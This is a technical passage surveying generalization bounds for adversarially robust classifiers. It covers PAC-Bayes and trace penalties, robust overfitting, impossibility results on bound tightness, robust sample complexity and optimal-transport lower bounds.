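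The second term is ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The third penalises the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so it favours weights in a flat part of the loss surface.

We can derive the same formula more directly by giving every weight the prior's variance $\sigma_0^2$. The KL term is then $\|w\|^2/2\sigma_0^2$, and the noise raises the loss by $\sigma_0^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/2$. The last approximation therefore cancels the effect of optimising the variances.

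The trace is too expensive to compute for a whole network, so Wang and colleagues use only the top layer, where it has a simple formula. Let $z$ be the vector of features that enters the top layer for an attacked image, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. The image contributes

$$\|z\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

For ten classes, the sum is 0.9 if the network assigns all of them the same probability, and about 0.02 if it gives one class a probability of 0.99. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confident mistake gets a small penalty too, and the cross-entropy has to prevent such mistakes.

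The training objective differs from the bound in several ways.

- The expansion drops all terms beyond the second order. They shrink like $\sigma_0^4$, but they involve fourth derivatives for every pair of weights, and a large network has a great many pairs.
- Replacing $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$ can only raise the objective, so this step is safe but loosens the bound.
- The penalty covers only the top layer. In an experiment with 500 points in the plane and a three-layer network, it lowered the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalising every layer did. Wang and colleagues also prove that curvature in a higher layer limits curvature in the layers below, but only for feed-forward ReLU networks. Their main experiments use Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have a different structure.
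- PGD stands in for the true maximum over the ball.
- Cross-entropy, which is unbounded, stands in for a loss between 0 and 1.

The bound would be vacuous here even without these differences. If the weights are as large as typical draws from $P$, the term $\|w\|^2/2\sigma_0^2$ is again about half the number of weights. The larger of the two Vision Transformers has about 300 million weights and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so with $\beta=m$ this term alone adds over 100 to the bound.

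### The methods side by side

Wang and colleagues compared their trace penalty with AWP, S2O and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which uses a running average of the weights during training. The table gives the percentage accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training plus the named method. The radius is 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Added method | CIFAR-10, large network | CIFAR-100, large network | ImageNet, smaller network | ImageNet, large network |
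|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| SWA | 61.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| S2O | 60.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Trace penalty | 61.7 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

The standard error is at most 0.5 points on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet. Most of the CIFAR differences are therefore too small to interpret, but the trace penalty's lead on ImageNet is much larger than the standard error. The CIFAR runs also used a million synthetic training images, which probably reduced overfitting and left less for a penalty to correct.

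The trace penalty reached 48.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet when combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked image. This was the state of the art in 2022, 2.7 points above the best competing method in the comparison. However, accuracy on unperturbed images was 70.1%, compared with 75.8% for the network in the table that reached 48.8% under attack. Putting less weight on robustness in TRADES raised accuracy on unperturbed images to 78.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 46.7%.

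In a test on CIFAR-10, the penalty needed no extra memory and slowed training by about 5%, whereas AWP slowed it by about a third.

### Learning rate, weight decay and robust overfitting

The learning rate and weight decay also affect terms in the bound, even when they are chosen for other reasons. Xu and Zhang study this effect by combining the linear form with a model of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small random batch of images. Their posterior $Q$ is the distribution of weights that this randomness produces.

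Consider a single direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, and let $z$ be the distance from the minimum. With learning rate $\eta$ and random gradient noise $\xi$, one step changes $z$ to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)z-\eta\xi.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, the factor in front of $z$ is below $-1$, so $z$ grows in magnitude at every step and the weights leave the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of steep valleys. If $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, the variance $s^2$ of the cloud settles where $s^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2s^2+\eta^2\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient noise.

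Xu and Zhang solve the version with momentum, in which each step also continues part of the previous one. With momentum $\mu$, the curvature must stay below $2(1+\mu)/\eta$, and this direction adds

$$\frac12\lambda s^2=\frac{\eta}{2(1-\mu)}\cdot\frac{\nu}{2-\eta\lambda/(1+\mu)}$$

to the bound. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\mu=0.9$ and cut the learning rate twice. The last column below is for an example direction with $\lambda=20$ and $\nu=1$.

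| Epochs | Learning rate | Limit on curvature | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0.1 | 38 | 0.53 |
| 100 to 150 | 0.01 | 380 | 0.026 |
| 150 to 200 | 0.001 | 3,800 | 0.0025 |

These limits explain a step in Xu and Zhang's account of robust overfitting. When the learning rate drops, the cloud contracts, and the curvature then grows because the lower rate lets training enter steeper valleys. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. The contribution grew again, and robust test accuracy fell while the training loss kept improving.

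Steeper curvature also keeps the weights within a narrower range, so most of its effect cancels out of the formula. If $\lambda$ rises from 5 to 20 at a learning rate of 0.01 while $\nu$ doubles, the contribution grows by a factor of 2.1, almost entirely because of the noise. With the same learning rate and doubling of $\nu$, the factor is 3.7 when $\lambda$ rises from 50 to 200, because the curvature is closer to its limit.

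The form of the adversarial loss may explain why adversarial training leads to steep valleys. For small perturbations in the Euclidean norm, this loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the ordinary loss's gradient with respect to the image. The length has a sharp point at zero, like the tip of a cone, so the loss surface can become more curved as training pushes the gradient towards zero. In the experiments, the large curvatures kept growing at the lowest learning rate under adversarial training, but fell close to zero under ordinary training.

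Weight decay enters the bound through the term $\|w\|^2/2\beta\sigma_0^2$, but the bound would be a poor guide to how much to use. Xu and Zhang set $\beta=\sqrt{50{,}000}$ and match $\sigma_0^2$ to the initial weights, which gives a pull towards zero of about $9w$. The weight decay in their training runs was $0.0005w$, about 18,000 times weaker. Even with $\beta=m$, it would be about 80 times weaker than the bound's pull. Weight decay also adds 0.0005 to the curvature in every direction. This is negligible in steep directions, but in flat ones it limits how far the posterior can spread. Xu and Zhang varied the dataset, perturbation radius, batch size and learning-rate schedule but kept weight decay fixed, so they didn't test its effect on overfitting.

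Their explanation has two weaknesses. They track only the 20 steepest directions of a network with about 11 million weights. A contracting cloud also raises the KL term, and if the variance fell tenfold in every direction, the bound would rise by more than 50,000. The explanation therefore holds only if the variance in the other directions changes very little when the learning rate drops.

The batch-size experiments are also hard to explain with the bound. Larger batches greatly reduced the gradient noise and left the curvature about the same, so the contribution from curvature should have shrunk, yet robust overfitting got worse. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the KL term, although they treat that term as roughly constant between learning-rate drops when they explain overfitting over time. Because the two terms move in opposite directions, the bound is consistent with overfitting getting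 either better or worse unless we compute their sum.

In Xu and Zhang's runs, AWP slowed the growth of curvature and reduced overfitting, but it left the training loss high. They suspect that AWP also flattens directions the network needs for robust features, and they propose a penalty that spares those directions. If such a penalty improved on AWP, that would be better evidence for their account than fitting curves after the fact.

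### How much credit the bound deserves

Adversarial training overfits so badly that almost any regulariser might help. Farnia and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under PGD with standard regularisers not inspired by their theorem.

| Regulariser | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% |
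| Batch normalisation | 100% | 54% |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% |
| Spectral cap, kernel only | 100% | 55% |
| Spectral cap, whole layer | 92% | 60% |

The standard regularisers each gained 4 to 7 points, compared with 12 for the spectral cap, so roughly half of the cap's benefit may be unrelated to the bound.

The two spectral rows suggest that the rest does depend on the norms. An earlier method caps the norm of a convolutional layer's small kernel, but the layer applies this kernel at many positions, so it can stretch its input by much more than the cap. With the cap at 1.6, the two convolutional layers had actual norms of 7.7 and 7.5, and the advantage over weight decay disappeared.

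The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Farnia and colleagues tuned the cap on the validation images but report only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. With 500 images, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of 5 points is suggestive at best. Weight decay isn't a neutral control either, since it shrinks the Frobenius norms, which also appear in $\Phi$. All these figures also come from the end of training, after robust overfitting has lowered accuracy, so stopping the unregularised network earlier might have narrowed the gap.

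The ImageNet results are stronger evidence that the choice of regulariser matters. On the large network, SWA and AWP changed robust accuracy by 0.2 points or less, while the trace penalty added 4.7 points. But S2O added 2.1 points even though its bound gives no real reason to penalise correlation, while AWP, which has a clearer link to the bound, added nothing. A penalty's success is therefore weak evidence that its derivation was sound.

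The trace penalty raised robust accuracy, but this doesn't show that it worked by reducing the curvature term it was derived from. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between sharpness and the robust gap. The penalty also shortens the feature vectors and makes the network more confident, and either effect could be responsible for the gain. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare it with penalties that produce the same feature lengths or confidence without targeting curvature.

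All this supports using bounds as a source of penalties. The most interesting evidence for the stronger claim, that the bound works as an objective, is the strength of the trace penalty. In theory this is $\sigma_0^2/2$, and Wang and colleagues suggest setting $\sigma_0^2$ to one over the number of input features. The top layer of their large network has 1,024 input features, which gives a strength of 0.00049. The best value they tried on ImageNet was 0.0005. The two are very close, but robust accuracy hardly changed between 0.0001 and 0.001, so a prediction several times smaller would have looked almost as good. They also tuned the weight decay separately, whereas the bound ties its strength to the same $\sigma_0^2$.

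## Why a bound valid for every distribution cannot be tight for all of them

Most of the bounds above are far larger than the errors they limit. Better proofs can remove some of this slack, as they did with the extra factor in the 2018 robust bounds, but they can't remove all of it. A bound that holds for every data distribution must also hold for distributions on which the same training procedure fails, and training data from those distributions can look the same as data from distributions on which it succeeds.

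### The order of the quantifiers

Fix a prior $P$ and write $B(Q,S)$ for the ceiling that the PAC-Bayes inequality puts on $R(Q)$. The guarantee is that for every $D$,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\big[R(Q)\le B(Q,S)\ \text{for all } Q\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

In the guarantee, the distribution $D$ is fixed first, then the sample is drawn, and then the posterior is chosen. The set of samples on which the bound fails therefore depends on $D$, and a sample that is typical of one distribution may be in that set for another. The guarantee limits the probability of failure under each $D$, but it doesn't ensure that the bound holds for every distribution at once on the sample we have.

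We can compute $B(Q,S)$ because it doesn't contain $D$. Other bounds have the form $B(Q,S,D)$, with terms such as the variance of the loss gradient over $D$. These bounds can be smaller when $D$ is easy, but to evaluate them we have to know or estimate those terms.

The constant 1 is a valid bound on any error rate, so we also want a bound to be tight, meaning close to the true error. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of distribution and learning algorithm. They prove that no bound computed from the sample and the trained classifier is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where the class of classifiers is too rich for a learner to identify a good one from the sample.

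### Same sample, same classifier, different error

The argument has four steps.

1. The class is flexible enough to fit both structured and random labels.
2. The bound depends only on the sample and the trained classifier.
3. The bound must hold whether or not the labels of unseen inputs continue the pattern in the sample.
4. If the sample and the classifier look the same in both cases, the bound has the same value in both. It must then be loose in the case where the error is small.

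Deep networks meet the first condition, since ordinary networks easily fitted random data in experiments from 2017. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits those experiments with renewing interest in the subject. The "if" in the last step needs more care.

Suppose that $D$ picks a photograph at random from a pool of 100,000 and attaches one of two labels, and that we draw 50,000 examples. Some photographs come up more than once, so the sample misses about 61% of the pool. If we keep the same sample but scramble the labels of the photographs outside it, the trained classifier and the bound stay the same, but the error rises to about 0.30.

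This isn't yet a proof. Under each distribution the bound may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of samples, and because we chose the scrambled labels after seeing the sample, our sample could be one of those.

Gastpar and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing every label in the pool by coin toss before drawing the sample. They compare two learners. One ignores the sample and always outputs the same classifier, which happens to match all the labels, so its error is 0. The other picks at random among the classifiers that fit the sample, so it guesses on the 61% of the pool missing from the sample and has an error of about 0.30. With either learner, the sample has random labels, and the classifier agrees with them and looks random everywhere else, so the pair of sample and classifier has exactly the same distribution. A bound that is valid for the guessing learner must be at least about 0.30 on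 almost all such pairs, so it must be equally large on almost all pairs from the learner with zero error.

The formal theorem uses the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If $m\le v/2$, any estimate of the error computed from the sample and the classifier is off by at least about 1/8 in one of these two situations, with probability about one half. An estimate can do better than an upper bound because it can lie between the two possible errors. The theorem doesn't show that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset.

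The argument also applies to robust error if the photographs are far enough apart that their $\varepsilon$-balls don't overlap and if, for every labelling of the photographs, the class contains a classifier that produces that labelling and is constant on each ball. For those classifiers, robust error equals ordinary error.

Where a PAC-Bayes bound is tight depends on the prior. If the posterior puts all its probability on a single labelling $h$ of the pool, the KL term is $\ln(1/P(h))$. Since the prior probabilities add up to at most 1, at most $e^{5000}$ labellings can have a KL term of 5,000 or less. With no training errors, the kl form gives each of these a ceiling of about 0.095. But the pool has $2^{100{,}000}\approx e^{69{,}315}$ labellings, so almost all of them have a worse bound under any prior. This matters little if real labels are among those the prior favours, but the inequality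 holds whether or not they are.

### Knowing the learning algorithm

The learner that happened to be right is unusual. We generally know how a network was trained, and a bound could use that knowledge. For example, if an algorithm always outputs the same classifier, that classifier's training error is an excellent estimate of its true error.

Gastpar and colleagues show that knowing the learning algorithm helps less than one might hope. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the label is the parity of some fixed subset of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The sample contains 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. Exactly two parities fit these examples, the first bit alone and the first bit combined with the third. They disagree whenever the third bit is 1, which is half of all inputs. An algorithm that prefers shorter rules picks the first bit alone, so its error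 is 0 if that is the true rule and 1/2 if the true rule includes the third bit. We can't tell which from these two examples, even with the algorithm's full code.

By the general theorem, if an algorithm does well on some of the possible distributions, but no algorithm can do well on others that produce similar samples, then no estimate of its error is accurate on all of them. For a version of the parity problem with 11 labels, Gastpar and colleagues consider algorithms that favour a particular family of rules and are given fewer examples than there are input coordinates. Any estimate of such an algorithm's error is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 on some distribution. For comparison, deciding by coin toss whether the algorithm was right or wrong would fail half the time. Although parity data differ from photographs, neural networks can represent parities, and some architectures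 provably learn them by gradient descent.

Gastpar and colleagues say their first theorem covers spectral-norm and PAC-Bayes flatness bounds, but acknowledge that others may read the definitions differently. Held-out data, as noted earlier, don't explain why a network generalises, which weakens the argument that we don't need uniform tightness because we can compare a bound with held-out error. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that researchers either state the distributions on which their bound should be tight or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off.

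### A simple class that PAC-Bayes cannot certify

In the cases so far, the learning problem was too hard for the sample size. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), found a failure on an easy problem. A threshold classifier on the whole numbers outputs $-1$ up to some number $k$ and $+1$ above it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any threshold that fits them to have an error below 1/4 with probability at least 99%, however large the numbers are.

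For every learning algorithm, sample size and number $K$, PAC-Bayes fails on some distribution that a threshold labels perfectly. Whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16 over samples from that distribution, either the KL term exceeds $K$ or the posterior's error exceeds 1/4.

In this statement, the prior $P$ is chosen after the distribution $D$, so choosing $P$ with full knowledge of $D$ doesn't help. The result does depend on choosing $D$ after the algorithm, because no single distribution is hard for all algorithms. If we know how the inputs are distributed before we choose the algorithm, we can pick ten thresholds such that every other threshold disagrees with one of them on at most 5% of inputs, and make $P$ uniform over the ten. The KL term is then at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$. If the best of the ten errs on 5% of 1,000 examples, the kl form gives a ceiling of 0.086 at $\delta=0.05$,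 whatever the size of the numbers.

Suppose an algorithm places its threshold at the largest training example labelled $-1$. This position takes many values as the sample varies, but a prior can give probability $1/k$ or more to at most $k$ of them. For most samples, the KL term is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of likely positions, which has no upper limit. Other algorithms might avoid this if their output depended on the numbers in some irregular way. However, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, to show that for every algorithm there is a large subset of the numbers on which its output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples. A similar argument applies on that subset.

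That subset can be tiny compared with the whole range, which makes the theorem weak in practice. For 50 examples, it is uninformative unless the range of numbers exceeds a tower of 50 exponentials. Livni and Moran call this weakness perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes can't explain everything that is learnable, but it doesn't explain why a bound for an image classifier is loose.

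The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) also records the objections that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist and that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too, and that the result holds for any class that contains one-dimensional thresholds, as linear classifiers in any dimension do. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, meaning classes for which an opponent who presents examples one at a time can force a learner to make any number of mistakes.

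### Uniform convergence and fixed networks

The bounds for fixed networks face a more specific objection. A uniform convergence bound limits the largest difference between true and empirical error over a whole class of classifiers. As *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) notes, it therefore covers the worst classifiers in the class as well as the best. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove that such a bound can remain loose even when the class is restricted to the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on typical samples from $D$.

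In their simplest example, each input consists of a useful part, $2yu$, and Gaussian noise in $n$ coordinates, each with variance $32/n$. Here $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. One pass of gradient descent gives a linear classifier with weights $2mu$ on the useful part and $\sum_i y_iz_i$ on the noise, where $z_i$ is the noise in training example $i$. The table shows the scores for $m=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, multiplied by the correct label so that a positive total means a correct answer.

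| Input | Useful part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | $0\pm1$ | $4\pm1$ |
| Training example | 4 | $32\pm1$ | $36\pm1$ |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32\pm1$ | $-28\pm1$ |

The classifier misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples, but it misclassifies every training example once we reverse that example's noise. Call the reversed training set $S'$. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. If we may exclude only a fraction $\delta$ of samples, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ neither $S$ nor $S'$ is excluded. A uniform bound must therefore cover the classifier trained on $S$ when we evaluate it on $S'$. Its empirical error on $S'$ is 1 and its true error is nearly 0, so the bound has to be almost 1, even though every classifier in the reduced class has low true error.

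The margin bounds for fixed networks start from PAC-Bayes, and look one-sided because they only limit the true error from above. The kl form behind them is two-sided, though, as Nagarajan and Kolter show in an appendix. We can see the problem directly. The proof gives each trained network $w$ its own posterior $Q_w$, and the resulting right-hand side $c$ of the kl form depends on $w$ but not on the sample we use for evaluation. Wherever $w$ errs, its noisy copies count as errors at margin $\gamma/2$, so on $S'$ their empirical loss is 1. On new data their loss is at most $b$, the fraction of examples on which $w$ lacks a lead of $\gamma$. The inequality holds for all posteriors at once, so on $S'$ it requires

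$$c\ge\mathrm{kl}(1\|b)=\ln\frac1b.$$

The empirical loss on the real training set is 0, so the same $c$ gives an upper bound of $1-e^{-c}\ge1-b$. If $b$ is 0.01, the bound is at least 0.99.

Viallard and colleagues use this appendix to classify the robust bounds of Farnia and colleagues as uniform-convergence bounds. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues passes from noisy copies to a fixed network in the same way, so the objection applies to it too. We can also add an adversary to the example. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt m$, so a Euclidean perturbation of length $1/(3\sqrt m)$ can lower the lead only from 4 to 2. With enough noise coordinates, the robust error is then close to 0, but the classifier still gets every example in $S'$ wrong.

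A bound for a random network can avoid this limitation, because the network's noise may be large enough to stop the copies from repeating the mistakes on $S'$. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that strong bounds for compressed or noisy networks work this way, and that the compression or added noise suppresses the part of the weights that has memorised noise.

They also found the effect in a trained ReLU network, which had to classify points in 1,000 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.1. To build $S'$, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in $S'$, even with 60,000 training points, although its error on new data was small and fell as the training set grew.

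In experiments on MNIST with $m$ training images, the test error of a five-layer network trained on one image at a time fell like $m^{-0.43}$, while the spectral bound of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like $m^{0.68}$. Doubling the data therefore lowered the error by about a quarter and raised the bound by about 60%. The bound grew because the product of spectral norms increased in proportion to $m$, which more than cancelled the $1/\sqrt m$ in the penalty. With larger batches the bounds behaved better.

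The result doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, or a truly one-sided bound, if one can be found. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), two replies from 2020 recover uniform convergence in similar problems, but only by studying a substitute predictor or a restricted setting.

### Some distributions make robustness expensive

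Everything so far also applies to ordinary error. Robust error depends on the distribution in another way, because two distributions can be equally easy to learn without an adversary but differ greatly in difficulty with one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a pair in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

In the Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt n$, and $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $n^{1/4}$. A linear classifier whose weights are the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training examples needs only one example to get its error below 1%. If an adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant, the same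 classifier needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$ examples to reach that error.

For instance, let $n=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, with every coordinate of $\theta$ equal to 1 or $-1$. After training on one example, the classifier scores the correct class higher by about $10{,}000\pm2{,}600$, so ordinary errors are very rare. The adversary can reduce this lead by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 10,200, which is enough to cause errors on roughly half of new examples. This sum is large because noise in the weights adds up in the absolute values, whereas it mostly cancels in the ordinary score. With four training examples, the weights are less noisy, so the adversary can reduce the lead by only about 5,400 and the robust error falls below 0.1%. Higher dimensions require more examples to reduce the noise enough.

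Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian and show that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n/\ln n$ examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 1/2. The best estimate of $\theta$ from the sample is a vector $\bar z$ with small coordinates. If none of them exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Conditional on the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. A valid bound must be large here because the robust error is large, so a large bound isn't loose in this case.

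In the second model, each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y\theta_i$ slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt n$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for robustness at the largest radii they can handle. But if we first replace every coordinate by its sign, one example is enough for robust learning too. An adversary with $\varepsilon<1$ can't change any sign, so this step removes the perturbation completely.

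On MNIST, which is nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer images for robustness after adding a thresholding layer. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that about $\sqrt n$ unlabelled inputs can close the gap between standard and robust error in the Gaussian model.

### Robust learning in the worst case

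One might expect these results to mean that robust learning is harder in general. For worst-case guarantees, it isn't. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that for any class of VC dimension $v$ and any perturbation sets, some algorithm reaches a robust error of at most $\alpha$ with a number of examples of order

$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha},$$

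provided that some classifier in the class has no robust errors. Without that condition, the denominator becomes $\alpha^2$ and $\alpha$ measures the excess over the best classifier in the class. Both rates match those for ordinary learning up to constants. Omar Montasser independently proved the first of them slightly earlier in 2026.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that minimising the empirical robust error, the idealised form of adversarial training, can fail even when a perfect classifier exists. For one class of VC dimension 1, every algorithm that must output a member of the class fails. Their algorithm, which combined several classifiers into a vote, always succeeded, but the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with the VC dimension $v$. The algorithm also had to consider every possible perturbation of each example, which Viallard and colleagues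 call intractable.

The new method, binomial bagging, is also a vote. It trains a robust minimiser on every subset of the sample and takes the majority. The bound on its error depends on $q$, the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust error when that one example is left out of training. The proof, for the case where a perfect classifier exists, is short.

1. For each of these $q$ examples, choose a perturbation that fools the vote. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example err there, which is at least a quarter of all the classifiers.
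2. It follows that at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers that err on $q/5$ or more of the chosen perturbations.
3. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most about $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of errors, so many of these subsets must share one pattern.
4. A classifier trained on an example is correct on all its perturbations. Every subset that produces the shared pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do so.

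The last two steps are compatible only if $q\le60v$. Averaged over samples, the vote's robust error is therefore at most about $60v/m$. With 50,000 examples, this bound is below 1 only for classes with $v\le833$, so it gives no guarantee for networks that can fit 50,000 random labels. The exact vote also needs $2^m$ classifiers.

These rates are consistent with the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers on $n$ coordinates have a VC dimension of about $n$, so the worst distribution requires on the order of $n$ examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian model is much easier, since ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes about $\sqrt n$. A guarantee for the worst distribution doesn't show this gap because it requires on the order of $n$ examples in both cases.

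### Adding knowledge of the distribution or the algorithm

The PAC-Bayes proof requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample, but the prior may depend on $D$. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) makes use of this freedom with "local" priors. Take a prior $P_D$ with density proportional to $p(h)e^{-\beta R(h)}$, which favours classifiers that really are good. We can't compute $P_D$, but for one particular posterior we can still bound the KL term. Let $Q$ be the minimiser of the linear form, which is impractical to sample for large networks. Its density is proportional to $p(h)e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}$. The normalising constants cancel when we add the two divergences:

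$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_D)+\mathrm{KL}(P_D\|Q)=\beta\Big[\big(R(Q)-\hat R(Q)\big)-\big(R(P_D)-\hat R(P_D)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket is close to zero because $P_D$ doesn't depend on the sample, so the KL term is at most about $\beta g$, where $g$ is the gap of $Q$. If we ignore the small confidence terms, the square-root form gives $g^2\le\beta g/2m$, or $g\le\beta/2m$.

This bound uses knowledge of the algorithm instead of knowledge of $D$. With $m=50{,}000$ and $\beta=5{,}000$, the gap is at most about 0.05, however many parameters the network has. But a small $\beta$ limits how closely $Q$ can fit the data. If $P$ treats all labellings of the photographs alike, $Q$ still errs on about 46% of the training examples. We know its error accurately because it has learned almost nothing, as the trade-off of Gastpar and colleagues would suggest. A better $P$ would let $Q$ learn more at the same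 $\beta$, but we would have to know which labellings to favour.

Data-dependent priors, such as the network that Mustafa and colleagues trained on 70% of CIFAR-10, contain information about $D$ from part of the sample, and we can compute the resulting bound. They also avoid the problem with thresholds. For every $D$, we can fit a threshold to the first 50 examples, put both $P$ and $Q$ on it, and use the remaining examples to bound its error with a KL term of zero. The bound is tight because we know the algorithm ignored the remaining examples, so they act as a test set. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) optimised both the bounds and the learning algorithms in a controlled experiment with little data, and an exact binomial test-set bound still did better than PAC-Bayes.

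Stability bounds bring in both the algorithm and the distribution. They ask how much the trained network's loss changes when we replace one training example with a fresh one. Earlier stability bounds for adversarial training took the same value for every $D$. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, add two properties of the distribution: the standard deviation $s$ of the gradient over examples, and the amount $r$ by which the expected adversarial loss at the starting weights exceeds its minimum. For a convex loss and one pass of $T$ steps with a small constant step size $a$, the expected gap is at most

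$$2\varepsilon L_x aLT+\frac{2aLT}{m}\Big((1+\sqrt2)s+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon L_xL}\Big)+\frac{4L\sqrt{arT}}{m}.$$

$L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_x$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the input. An easy distribution, with consistent gradients and a good starting point, makes $s$ and $r$ small, which lowers the bound.

With an adversary, however, the first term can be much larger than the rest, and it contains neither $s$ nor $r$. For example, with $L=L_x=1$, $\varepsilon=0.03$, $a=0.01$, $s=0.5$, $r=2$ and one pass over 50,000 examples, the first term is 30 and the others add up to about 0.04, so knowledge of the distribution improves only the 0.04. Wang, Liu and Gao also treat non-convex losses, under stronger smoothness assumptions, with a bound that depends on the curvature at the starting weights.

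To compute the bound, we would have to estimate $s$ and $r$. The starting weights don't depend on the sample, so the training data give a fair estimate of the loss at those weights, and $r$ can't exceed that loss. The limit on $s$ is harder to check because it must hold at every step, and the weights at later steps depend on the data.

The guarantee is also weaker in kind, because it bounds the gap on average over samples rather than with probability $1-\delta$ for the sample we have. We can't always turn an average bound into a high-probability bound without loss. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) constructs a learning problem in which a bound on the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, while any PAC-Bayes bound of the usual form must either shrink slowly as $m$ grows or grow quickly as $\delta$ decreases.

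## What a bound says about the unknown distribution

The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on $D$, written $R^*$, is no higher than the robust error of a trained network. If a valid bound shows that the network's robust error is at most $b$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples, then $R^*\le b$ with at least the same probability. This also holds for a Gibbs classifier, because if the average robust error over $Q$ is at most $b$, at least one network in $Q$ has a robust error of at most $b$. Since $R^*$ depends only on $D$ and the permitted perturbations, the bound limits how much the classes in $D$ can overlap.

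### From a bound to class separation

Suppose two inputs from different classes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The adversary can move either one to the midpoint between them, where any label is wrong for one of the two. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this observation to derive an exact formula for the lowest adversarial error any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes.

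Pair up the classes so that all the probability in one has a partner in the other. A pair costs 0 if its inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart and 1 otherwise. Let $T$ be the lowest average cost of any pairing, which mathematicians call an optimal transport cost. Then

$$R^*=\frac{1-T}{2}.$$

In the optimal pairing, a fraction $1-T$ of the pairs lie within $2\varepsilon$. Every classifier errs on at least one member of each such pair, so it errs on at least $(1-T)/2$ of all examples. The harder half of the proof shows that some classifier achieves this bound. For finite data, that half is essentially König's theorem on matchings in graphs. The classifier can be any measurable function, but the set of permitted perturbations must be closed and not grow suddenly as the input changes. Norm balls satisfy both conditions.

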